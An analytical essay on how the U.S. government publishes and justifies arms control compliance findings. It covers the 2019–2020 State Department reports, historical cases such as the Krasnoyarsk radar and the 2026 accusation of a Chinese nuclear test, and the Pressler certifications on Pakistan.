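The State Department released the longer version in August. Bugos summarized it, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report on “Adherence to and Compliance* (2019) reprinted long extracts. The table compares the August version with the April text.

| Subject | April 2019 | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and the INF Treaty | No finding | Violation; Russia had fielded several battalions of the forbidden missile by the end of 2018 |
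| Iran and nuclear weapons | Concern about archives and scientists, and possible future breaches | Similar concerns, with the intelligence agencies' assessment that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a weapon |
| North Korea's nuclear program | One paragraph on unresolved violations | An account of its six tests and of the 2018 demolition at its test site, which was "almost certainly reversible" |
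| Biological weapons | General trends; no finding on any current government | North Korea in violation; concerns about China; Iran had not abandoned its intention to do offensive research |
| Nuclear testing | Nothing | Russia not keeping to the American "zero-yield" standard, which permits no nuclear explosive energy at all; questions about China |
| US compliance | Review procedures and a general conclusion | Also answers to Russia's accusations under the INF Treaty |

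Some of these differences have an innocent explanation. In the 2018 edition, State had said that its information on the testing moratoria was classified. On May 29, 2019, six weeks after the April report, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency discussed suspected Russian and Chinese testing in a public speech, which State then cited in the August text. Secrecy does not explain the omission of the INF finding, which State had published for years.

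In the longer text, State added both the reassuring assessment of Iran's nuclear work and a serious accusation about biological weapons. If State's only purpose in April had been to make Iran look as bad as possible, it would probably have included the accusation then. Its omission slightly favors haste or incompetence as the explanation, though officials may still have been arguing over the biological weapons language then.

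State's public account of the two versions was wrong. At the U.S. State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2019) on August 21, the spokeswoman Morgan Ortagus said she understood that the April report was classified, although State had posted a version marked "UNCLASSIFIED". She also said that the August version included no developments after April 15, which is hard to reconcile with its use of the May speech. She had received the information just before the briefing, so she may simply have been confused about which documents were public.

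### How accurate sentences can mislead

In April, the State Department wrote that undeclared nuclear material in Iran could violate Article III if Iran had no satisfactory explanation for it. This is correct, but it would be equally true of Japan or Brazil, which have accepted the same treaty obligation. Someone checking the passage on Iran sentence by sentence might have found little to correct. But the sentence appeared next to a description of hidden archives, and a reader who was not told what the intelligence agencies had concluded about Iran's current work could easily have believed that Iran was probably building a bomb.

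In the August text, State added the intelligence agencies' assessment that Iran was "not currently undertaking the key nuclear weapons development activities" that a device would require. It also kept its warning that Iran had preserved documents and personnel for a possible future program. Together, the two statements describe a country that had stopped the key work but kept the means to resume it. With only the warning, a reader could not tell whether the work had stopped.

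The law requires the intelligence chief to concur in the report, but that may be a poor safeguard against omissions. He can rebut a false sentence with contrary evidence, but to object to an omission he has to argue about emphasis, and State can reply that the missing point is in the annex. The chairmen's press release described the April report as prepared with the required concurrence, yet intelligence officials were among those who objected to it. If the intelligence chief did concur, he may have been vouching for each statement but not for the overall impression.

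Anyone could compare the April text with the 2018 edition and see that the INF finding and the entry on Burma were missing, but not why. The evidence might have become secret, the question might have been resolved, or State might have preferred not to publish the passage. Only someone who had read both the public text and the annex could tell that State still held the material and had itself marked it as fit for release.

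Selective omission is politicization if officials choose what to publish to suit a policy. The evidence for that motive in 2019 comes mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom may have had their own quarrels with Poblete. There is much stronger evidence that State withheld unclassified material.

### The opposite charge

On August 22, 2019, a television report accused the State Department of hiding evidence against Iran. In *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence*, Rosen (2019) cited officials who said an earlier draft had described intercepted communications about Iranian attempts to buy items for developing nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. The published version contained only "concerns" about possible violations and a discussion of the archive Israel had seized in Tehran.

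This accusation is much harder to test than the chairmen's. Interception is one of the methods governments most want to protect, so State might have had legitimate reasons to remove the details from the public text. The removal would be more troubling if State had also weakened the finding or kept the intercepts from cleared members of Congress. Neither possibility can be checked from the paragraph marks, which don't show what an earlier draft contained.

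State could have both exaggerated the case against Iran in April and understated it in August, particularly if different people wrote the two texts. Rosen reported that the controversy had led State to move the drafting from Poblete's bureau to the one responsible for nonproliferation. When a reporter asked Ortagus which bureau had written the August version, she did not name one. If the move happened, it was apparently temporary, because Kimball's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* names the original bureau as the author of the 2020 report.

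### The 2020 edition and its missing evidence

State again sent Congress a short text in April 2020 and the full one in June. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis 2020) says the pandemic reportedly delayed the full report. The short text improved on the previous year's because State called it an executive summary and included findings on individual countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

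Critics now complained that State was publishing accusations without the evidence for them. FAS pointed to the findings on nuclear testing. State asserted that Russia had conducted experiments that "created nuclear yield", but said in the next sentence that it did not know how many, "if any", self-sustaining nuclear experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. Both statements can be true if the first refers to earlier years, but the public text contained no evidence for either, and State referred readers to the classified annex. On China, State wrote only that it could not rule out activities inconsistent with the country's testing moratorium.

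Careful readers disagreed about what State was alleging. Loftis corrected early news reports that the United States had concluded China carried out secret tests, noting that State had only raised concerns. But *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, took the 2020 report to suggest that both Russia and China had conducted tests with some nuclear yield. Evidence in the public text might have shown which reading was right.

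FAS also found selective omission in the 2020 edition. State devoted three and a half pages to the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, pledges Washington and Moscow made in 1991 and 1992 to reduce their shorter-range nuclear weapons, and accused Russia of breaking part of its pledge. It did not mention an American plan for a new nuclear cruise missile at sea, which in FAS's view would break the American pledge. FAS argued that the administration was using the report to justify abandoning treaties. State's finding that Russia was complying with New START fits poorly with that argument, because the administration was reluctant to extend the treaty and a Russian violation would have given it a reason not to.

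Another defense of the report was that its findings were consistent with earlier ones. CSIS observed that many of the findings matched those of earlier years, though the tone and details varied. Christopher Ford, a senior State official, made a similar case about the findings against Moscow since 1984 in his essay *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, which State published in June 2020. Agreement across several administrations makes it less likely that officials invented a finding to suit the policy of 2020. This argument supports the testing claims less strongly, since State had kept its information on the moratoria secret as recently as 2018. Even an old finding may rest on the same classified evidence each time State repeats it.

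## Compliance findings checked against later evidence

Outsiders can sometimes check a compliance finding years later, once the accused state has admitted the breach, an ally has gathered its own evidence or scientists have obtained better data. Judged by later evidence, the United States was right in the 1980s about a Soviet radar but probably wrong about the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Its allies took more than four years to agree publicly with its finding that a Russian cruise missile broke a treaty. Its 2026 charge that China had tested a nuclear device remains unresolved.

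### The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to put new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help direct interceptors against incoming missiles, and the treaty tightly limited such defenses. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. In his next report, in February 1985, he called it a violation without that qualifier.

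The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It did not dispute the radar's location or the direction it faced, so outsiders only had to judge whether the explanation was plausible. In September 1987, Soviet officials let members of Congress tour the unfinished radar. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down.

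Few findings get such strong confirmation, because a government rarely admits to breaking a treaty. Shevardnadze spoke when Soviet leaders were openly criticizing much of their predecessors' conduct. Different Soviet leaders might have kept to the space-tracking story, and the American finding would have been just as correct but harder to confirm.

### Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

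In the same January 1984 report, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation" of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The two countries had signed it in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The treaty still lacked the Senate's consent and was "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", according to *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk.

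The charge depended on how analysts converted earthquake-style magnitudes into explosive yields. The usual formula is

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude that distant stations measure and Y is the yield in kilotons. Scientists find the constants a and b from explosions whose yield they already know. If b is 0.75, a typical value, a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by only 0.75, so a small error in magnitude or in a produces a large error in yield.

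The constant a depends on the geology of the test site. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock far below the surface absorbs much of the energy of passing seismic waves. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on older and colder rock that transmits the waves better, so an explosion there registers a higher magnitude at distant stations than one of the same size in Nevada. If the difference is 0.3 magnitude units, the Nevada formula overstates a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would appear to be about 250 kilotons.

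Both sides knew about this effect and argued over the size of the correction. Seismologists outside the government could join the argument because research stations around the world had recorded the Soviet tests, and many of these seismologists thought the official correction was too small. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the pattern of estimated yields was consistent with Soviet observance of the limit.

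Later that year the two governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the device, so their yield estimates did not depend on distant seismometers. They then agreed on new rules for on-site measurement, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. The evidence for a pattern of cheating had largely disappeared, although each estimate has a margin of error and some Soviet tests may still have exceeded 150 kilotons. The U.S. government had at least signaled its uncertainty by using the word "likely" in its finding.

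### Russia's ground-launched cruise missile

In July 2014, the State Department determined that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. It expressed no doubt, but published almost nothing that an outsider could check. The public text did not name the missile or say when, where or how far Russia had flown it.

American officials had raised the matter with Russia in May 2013, more than a year before the finding. Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had begun flight-testing the missile in the late 2000s. The U.S. government withheld the missile's designation, 9M729, until late 2017, so Russia could claim not to know which missile American officials meant. Once the name was public, Russia acknowledged the missile but maintained that its range was below the treaty's 500-kilometer threshold.

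Coats also explained how Russia had hidden the violation. Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for tests of missiles that would not be based on land. It had then flown the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Either series of tests could have looked legal on its own. To find the violation, an analyst had to know that both used the same missile, which no commercial satellite photograph could establish.

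NATO moved toward the American position in stages. In December 2017 the allies said a Russian missile system raised serious concerns, and in July 2018 they called a violation the most plausible explanation. They formally endorsed the American finding on December 4, 2018. A few days earlier, the Dutch government had told its parliament that it could confirm the violation from its own intelligence.

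The Dutch confirmation is stronger evidence than the alliance's joint statement. Most allies relied at least partly on information the United States had shared, and by December they had a political reason to agree, because President Trump had announced in October that he would leave the treaty. Russia has never admitted the violation, but the public case is still fairly strong, since it includes a specific account of the deception and confirmation by a government with its own sources.

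### What State had reported about Chinese testing

Before February 2026, when DiNanno accused China of testing a nuclear device on June 22, 2020, State had published only concerns about Chinese testing. In its strongest wording, in the August 2019 edition, State wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018. The Arms Control Association notes that State did not conclude that China had violated the test-ban treaty, and that an "experiment" can be an activity the treaty allows.

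In April 2020 State expressed concern about activity during 2019 at Lop Nur, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang (Tate, 2020). The full 2020 edition mentioned explosive containment chambers, extensive digging and interference with data from monitoring stations. The test-ban organization disputed the claim about the data, according to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted that State had published this edition in the same month as the alleged test. State announced the edition on June 23, one day after the date DiNanno later gave for the alleged test, but the edition covered events in 2019, so it could not have included the test anyway.

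The edition that could have covered it came out in April 2021. In it, State wrote that China was possibly preparing to operate Lop Nur year-round and was not open about its testing activities. According to Bugos and Masterson, that edition did not repeat the 2019 statement that China had probably carried out tests or experiments. In the April 2025 edition, State still recorded only an adherence concern about China.

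The 2026 accusation was therefore much firmer than anything the State Department had published for the year in question. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, calls it the most far-reaching American charge against China since both countries signed the treaty in 1996. Secrecy could explain the change. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified information about the test (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). If so, earlier classified annexes may have contained the finding, and cleared members of Congress could check.

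Better analysis is another possibility. Between 2021 and 2023 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to learn what its instruments would record during a concealed nuclear test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS, suggests that these experiments may have helped the government reinterpret its data from June 2020, but offers no evidence that they did.

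Or the administration may have had a new reason to make the accusation. On October 30, 2025, Trump had said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before accusing China. Chinese officials call the charge a pretext for American testing. The charge could still be true, but DiNanno made it in a speech, without the concurrence that a compliance report needs.

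### What the monitoring stations recorded

DiNanno gave only a date. On February 17, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw added a time, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, and a magnitude of 2.75. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded the event, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Outside seismologists could then use the exact time to find and examine the signal.

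The test-ban organization's two statements that month appear to conflict. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), published on February 6, Floyd said that the monitoring network had detected no event on June 22 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that further analysis had not changed that. On February 17, after Yeaw's remarks, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at that time on June 22. Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear test. He said that the organization could not confidently assess their cause "with this data alone".

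The statements are compatible, but a reader of only the earlier one could easily have thought that the instruments recorded nothing. In that statement, Floyd was answering reports of tests with yields "in the hundreds of tonnes". DiNanno had used a similar figure for tests that China was preparing, but he gave no yield for the event of June 22, 2020. Hansler and Atwood, among others, applied the figure to that event, which made the accusation sound easier to refute than it was.

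An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward and produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, a fault breaks and the rock on either side shifts, which tends to produce stronger shear waves that move the ground sideways (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found compressional waves that were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But an earthquake can send unusually strong compressional waves in some directions, and only one station recorded this event well. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

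Yeaw's certainty varied. On February 17 he said there was "very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion", according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Six days later he told diplomats in Geneva that it was "a probable explosion", a judgment he based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. He also said in that speech that the signals pointed to a single explosion and were not typical of mining, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

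Even proof of an explosion would not show that it was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way as a small nuclear one. To show that a chain reaction had taken place, the United States would need other evidence, such as escaped radioactive gas or intercepted communications. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear program at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, takes the accusation seriously partly because secret intelligence may support it, though the public cannot know whether it does.

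The location is uncertain too. Floyd's coordinates put the two events roughly 60 kilometers apart, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts both more than 100 kilometers from the former test site. That would be a serious problem for the American account if the positions were precise, but NORSAR warned that such a weak signal cannot be located precisely.

### How much a cavity could hide

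Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that if the event was an explosion in close contact with the surrounding rock, its yield was perhaps tens of tons of TNT. DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavity to weaken the seismic waves. The hot gas spreads out before it reaches the cavity walls, so it pushes on them less hard. The *decoupling factor* is the real yield divided by the yield estimated from the seismic waves.

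Published factors differ widely. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study for salt and hard rock. The figures for tunnels come from chemical explosions, which Kitov (2026) discusses in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. The last column uses 20 tons as an example apparent yield.

| Setting | Decoupling factor | Real yield if the event looked like 20 tons |
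|---|---|---|
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | About 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 400 to 800 tons |
| Large cavity in a salt dome | Up to 70 | Up to 1,400 tons |

The same weak signal could thus come from 20 tons exploded without a cavity or from more than a kiloton in a salt cavity. Analysts also disagree about the ground at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez consider it suitable for decoupling because the site is built into a salt lake, but the Arms Control Association notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. Salt on the surface does not prove that a thick layer of salt lies deep enough to contain an explosion. Kitov adds that in hard rock, gas may seep out through cracks and reveal a test that seismometers missed.

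An allegation of decoupling is hard to refute, since a weak signal, or none, can count as evidence that the concealment worked. But the method leaves physical signs that outsiders can look for. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 meters in radius. A sphere that size has a volume of about 33,500 cubic meters, and workers have to put the excavated rock somewhere.

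Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. China might have dug the cavity before March or used another part of the site, and a test in an existing tunnel might have left no sign visible in the images. Rodgers and Bermudez call their result inconclusive. They also found no seismic event at Lop Nur in the geological databases they searched, but those databases are unlikely to list such a weak signal.

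Kitov instead reprocessed the monitoring network's own recordings. His method, *waveform cross-correlation*, compares new signals with recordings of known events in the same area and can detect matches too weak for ordinary processing. He did not know the time of the alleged test, so he searched June 21 to 23, using 76 earlier events as templates. He found 30 events in the region, 12 of them on June 22. Most of the 30 occurred in the daytime, which suggests open-pit mining and other industry.

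This analysis found about a dozen small events in the area that day, which weakens the argument that any such event must be suspicious. It does not show that the event the United States cited was a mining blast. The program produced the list automatically, and analysts still have to review it. Only one event in the region had made the organization's official bulletin for June 22. It came more than an hour after the alleged test and had a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be mistaken for a mining blast.

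The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications. China and the United States, which made the accusation, have both signed the treaty but not ratified it, so both are holding up the inspections that could test the charge. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where DiNanno had made the accusation, that the monitoring network "was never meant to stand alone". Yeaw complained at the conference that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its Nevada site.

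On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) explained in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion in a tunnel. If the government published the recordings, seismologists could compare them with the 2020 signal.

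Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration is also pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed such visits in response to the accusation. A short tour of sites the host selects would do little to settle what happened in 2020, but inspectors who could choose a tunnel and take samples might learn much more.

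### The judgment on Iran that the President dismissed

A government can also remain unconvinced by its own finding. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorized a return to the weapons program he suspended in 2003. In its compliance report the next month, the State Department made a narrower judgment, consistent with her testimony, that Iran had not manufactured a weapon in 2024.

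On June 17, 2025, a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony. He replied, "I don't care what she said," and added that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. Within days American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The United States and Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities again on February 28, 2026, at the start of a six-week war, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

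Trump and Gabbard were partly talking about different things. Gabbard had described what Iran's leaders had decided, but a country can also be close to a weapon if it could build one quickly once its leaders decided to. Before the strikes, she said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it chose to finish the work. But Trump did not present his view as an interpretation of her evidence. He dismissed her judgment without publicly offering any intelligence that contradicted it.

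The President was legally free to disregard the published judgment, because the compliance report does not bind him. The bombing did not show whether the intelligence agencies had been right about what Iran's leaders had decided, because damage to enrichment plants is not evidence of that decision. Iran could not have relied on the published judgment to predict what the United States would do.

### Why some findings persuaded outsiders

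| Finding | Certainty the government stated | Public evidence | Who could check it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | "Almost certainly" a violation, then simply a violation | Location and direction, which Moscow did not dispute | Visiting members of Congress and outside experts | Moscow conceded in 1989 |
| Soviet test yields | "Likely violation" | Seismic recordings from around the world | Independent seismologists | Later evidence favored Soviet compliance |
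| Russian cruise missile | Violation | Almost none in 2014; name and test method by late 2018 | Allied intelligence services | NATO agreed in December 2018; Russia denies it |
| Chinese nuclear test | A nuclear test, based in public on a "probable explosion" | One weak seismic signal | Seismologists and image analysts, in part | Unresolved |
| No Iranian weapons work | Stated without qualification | The conclusion only | Cleared members of Congress, in part | The President dismissed it |

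Outsiders were persuaded when they could check for themselves the fact the charge depended on. At Krasnoyarsk that fact was the position of a building. For the Russian missile it was a link between two series of tests, and the allies endorsed the finding only after the United States had shared intelligence and at least one ally had confirmed the violation from its own. Seismologists also had independent access to the Soviet test data, and many rejected the charge as a result. Such access can also clear a suspect. Rudaw reported, for example, that Floyd rejected social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

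The government's stated certainty was a poor guide to whether others would believe it. The State Department was as firm about the Russian missile in 2014 as in 2018, but the allies did not publicly agree until 2018. Specific details helped more than stated certainty did. Once officials named the missile, Russia could no longer claim not to know which one they meant, and after Yeaw gave the time of the alleged Chinese test, the test-ban organization and NORSAR could examine the signal. Both details had been secret, and the government released them without publishing the rest of its intelligence.

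The Chinese case has not reached that point, because the public evidence concerns only whether there was an explosion, and the accusation is that the explosion was nuclear. The US government may well have evidence that it was. If so, it could share that evidence in confidence with a government able to check it independently, as it did with the Russian missile.

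## Certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device, 1985 to 1990

Under the Pressler amendment, President Reagan and then President George H. W. Bush certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device, which allowed American aid to continue. In October 1990 Bush did not renew the certification, and the law cut off the aid. By then the US government had believed for at least three years that Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium. The earlier certifications could still have been true, because they covered whether Pakistan possessed a device, not how close it was to having one.

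### The two tests

For each fiscal year in which Pakistan was to get aid or arms, the President had to certify that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the proposed aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one.

In 2017, a nuclear historian at the University of Lahore wrote in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the certification about possession was factual and the one about risk, which was a forecast, was "judgemental".

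Reagan told the Speaker of the House in December 1987 that aid was "the most effective means" of dissuading Pakistan from acquiring nuclear devices. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), thought Pakistan would hold back only if it expected to lose the aid. They could have disagreed about this forecast even after reading the same intelligence. But aid restrains a government that fears losing it, and each new certification gave Pakistan less reason to fear that.

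According to the historian in Dawn, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee first adopted a much stricter text in the spring of 1984. That text, by the Democrats Alan Cranston and John Glenn, would also have required the President to certify that Pakistan was not developing or acquiring a device. Within weeks the committee voted nine to eight to replace it with a version from three Republicans, including Larry Pressler of South Dakota. The new version left out development and added the forecast about aid.

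The historian concludes that Congress wrote the amendment to keep aid going. Senator Pressler remembered a tougher purpose. In *The Making of Pressler Amendment*, an excerpt from his book, he wrote that he had expected the forecast to be impossible for any President to certify, and that he was "astounded" when Reagan never enforced the law. But he also wrote that Congress passed the amendment at the Reagan administration's request and that Cranston's text would have cut off aid sooner. Both points fit the historian's account better than Pressler's, because an administration that wanted to keep arming Pakistan would hardly have asked for a condition it expected to be unable to meet.

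### What counted as possessing a device

Making a uranium bomb takes several steps, and a government can complete nearly all of them and stop before it has a bomb. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent. Chemists then turn the enriched uranium gas into metal, which machinists shape into a core. The bomb also needs conventional explosives to compress the core and a source of neutrons to start the reaction.

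Congress did not say where along this path possession began. Other laws and treaties use the words "manufacturing" or "acquiring", and the historian in Dawn says that no earlier law had used "possess", so lawyers had no precedent. Legal advisers at the State Department concluded in a report that a country possessed a device if it had every necessary component, even if it kept the parts in different places. In their reading, a country did not possess one if it lacked any essential element, whether it was unable to make the missing part or had chosen not to.

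The table applies that reading, and the wording of the rejected Cranston–Glenn text, to four stages of a weapons program.

| What the country has | Could the President certify under the lawyers' reading of "possess"? | Could he have certified under the Cranston–Glenn text? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium, but no metal core | Yes | Probably not, since this suggests that it is developing a device |
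| A metal core, but no working neutron source | Yes | No |
| Every essential component, stored in separate places | No | No |
| An assembled device | No | No |

The lawyers' reading meant Pakistan could not escape the law by keeping a finished bomb in pieces, but it left a larger loophole. A country that had everything except the core, and could make a core in two weeks, still did not possess a device. The lawyers warned of "grey areas" that depended on when a country decided to stop short, but did not say how close it could come to a bomb before it counted as possessing one.

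Their report did not represent the State Department's official view. The historian says the report justified the Reagan administration's position, but that does not prove that Reagan or his advisers relied on it when he signed the certification.

### What officials knew

American officials had distrusted Pakistan's assurances for years. In 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Walters told him that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's covert nuclear activities, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia denied it, and Walters reported to Washington that Zia either did not know about the activities or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", according to an AFP report in Dawn.

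*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015), a collection of declassified documents, traces the 5 percent ceiling to 1984, when Zia orally assured the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above that level. Uranium enriched to 5 percent can fuel power reactors but is not enough for weapons. Reagan wrote to Zia on September 12, 1984, thanking him for the assurance and warning that going higher would have the same implications for American aid as other forbidden steps. Adelman had wanted Reagan to threaten explicitly to cut off aid, but Reagan did not. In his reply, Zia denied any intention of making a bomb but did not mention the 5 percent ceiling.

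In May 1986 Representative Stephen Solarz told Zia, on the basis of US intelligence, that the enrichment plant at Kahuta was producing weapons-grade uranium. The Pakistanis denied it and refused independent verification as an intrusion on their sovereignty. *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a newspaper article in a CIA file, evidently from that autumn, reported Reagan's latest certification alongside intelligence of "dramatic progress" toward a weapon. An official told the paper that no one should take the certification as American approval of the program.

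In August 1987 Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that enrichment at Kahuta had passed 90 percent, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). Zia laughed it off and said the United States "will have to accept my word".

The Pressler amendment didn't penalize any of this. Zia had broken his promise to Reagan, but the amendment didn't mention enrichment, and the lawyers considered weapons-grade uranium only one ingredient of a device. A member of Congress who knew the intelligence, as Solarz did, would have understood how little the certification covered, but someone who read only the certification might well have thought Pakistan was far from a bomb.

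### Adelman's dissent and Reagan's certification

In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani national who was trying to buy a high-strength steel suited to enrichment centrifuges. He also wanted beryllium, a metal used in a bomb's neutron source. The arrest came shortly before Pakistan's exemption from a separate law, the Symington amendment, was due to expire on September 30. That law banned aid to countries like Pakistan that built enrichment plants outside international safeguards. To continue aid, the administration needed a new exemption from Congress as well as a Pressler certification.

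Adelman had been pressing for a harder line since at least the previous year, when he wrote to the White House about certification and the limits Reagan had set for Zia (Adelman 1986, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Programs and US Security Assistance*). The National Security Archive has published what is evidently the same memo. In it, Adelman predicts that Zia "will blink" if the United States backs its warnings with action, and that more words alone would only strengthen Zia's belief that "he can lie to us".

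On November 4, 1987, Adelman advised Armacost to delay any certification until January. *Certification on Pakistan* (Adelman 1987), a memo to the President, notes that by November 21 Secretary of State George Shultz had recommended that the United States "now certify". Adelman asked Reagan to wait. He argued that delay would do little harm, since aid deliveries would not resume until December anyway, and would give Pakistan a reason to stop enriching uranium and rein in its smugglers.

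Going by the archive's summaries of the two memos, Adelman objected to the timing of the certification and the signal that a prompt one would send, but did not argue that Pakistan had a device. That is some evidence that the factual statement was defensible, because Adelman was the administration's most determined critic of Pakistan and had good reason to challenge the statement if he thought it false. It is not conclusive, because he may have thought that the President was more likely to accept a delay than a refusal.

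On December 17, Reagan signed a certification that Pakistan had no nuclear device and that aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The same day, a U.S. jury convicted Pervez on five counts, including conspiracy and attempting to export beryllium without a license. According to a State Department report, the jurors accepted that he was part of a plot to supply a program "aimed at producing nuclear bombs".

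The conviction was consistent with the finding that Pakistan had no device, since a government might buy parts whether or not it had a finished bomb. But it was evidence against the forecast, because years of American aid had not stopped Pakistani agents from trying to buy bomb materials in the United States. Reagan could reply that Pakistan would have moved faster without aid, and nobody could have disproved that.

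Congress shared the responsibility. On December 22, five days after Reagan signed, it renewed Pakistan's exemption from the Symington amendment until April 1990, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. By then, Solarz and others had been publicly discussing the Pervez case for months. The section containing the Pressler condition also provides that security assistance "shall be made available" to help Pakistan face the Soviet threat from Afghanistan. A President who read the whole section could reasonably conclude that Congress wanted him to certify if he honestly could.

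### How an automatic penalty presses on the facts

The administration's main reason for keeping the aid was the war in Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were fighting guerrillas whom the United States armed through Pakistan. Cutting off Pakistan could have closed the guerrillas' main supply route. In its talking points for Congress after the arrest, the State Department opposed a "hasty reaction" because it might weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow on a settlement. The original Pressler amendment allowed no milder penalty, because it stopped economic and military aid together.

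A second 1985 law, the *Solarz amendment*, shows what a President does when a penalty is that severe but he can avoid imposing it. The law banned aid to any country without recognized nuclear weapons that illegally exported, or tried to export, American goods for use in making a nuclear device. The acts of a country's agents counted as its own. Norman Wulf of ACDA concluded within days of the Pervez arrest that the case probably met every condition.

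The dispute over the penalty had already turned into a dispute over how much proof the President needed. State Department lawyers were more cautious and wanted to see documents that the Canadian police had seized from Pervez. They also considered whether the President could wait for the end of the trial. Solarz answered that Congress meant the President to act on a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that the charge is more likely true than not. Adelman feared that the lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law.

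At a House hearing on July 22, 1987, Representative James Leach, a Republican from Iowa, said the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He suggested intermediate sanctions, such as a partial cut in aid. His point was that a threat to end all aid is hard to believe when the government making it also needs the relationship.

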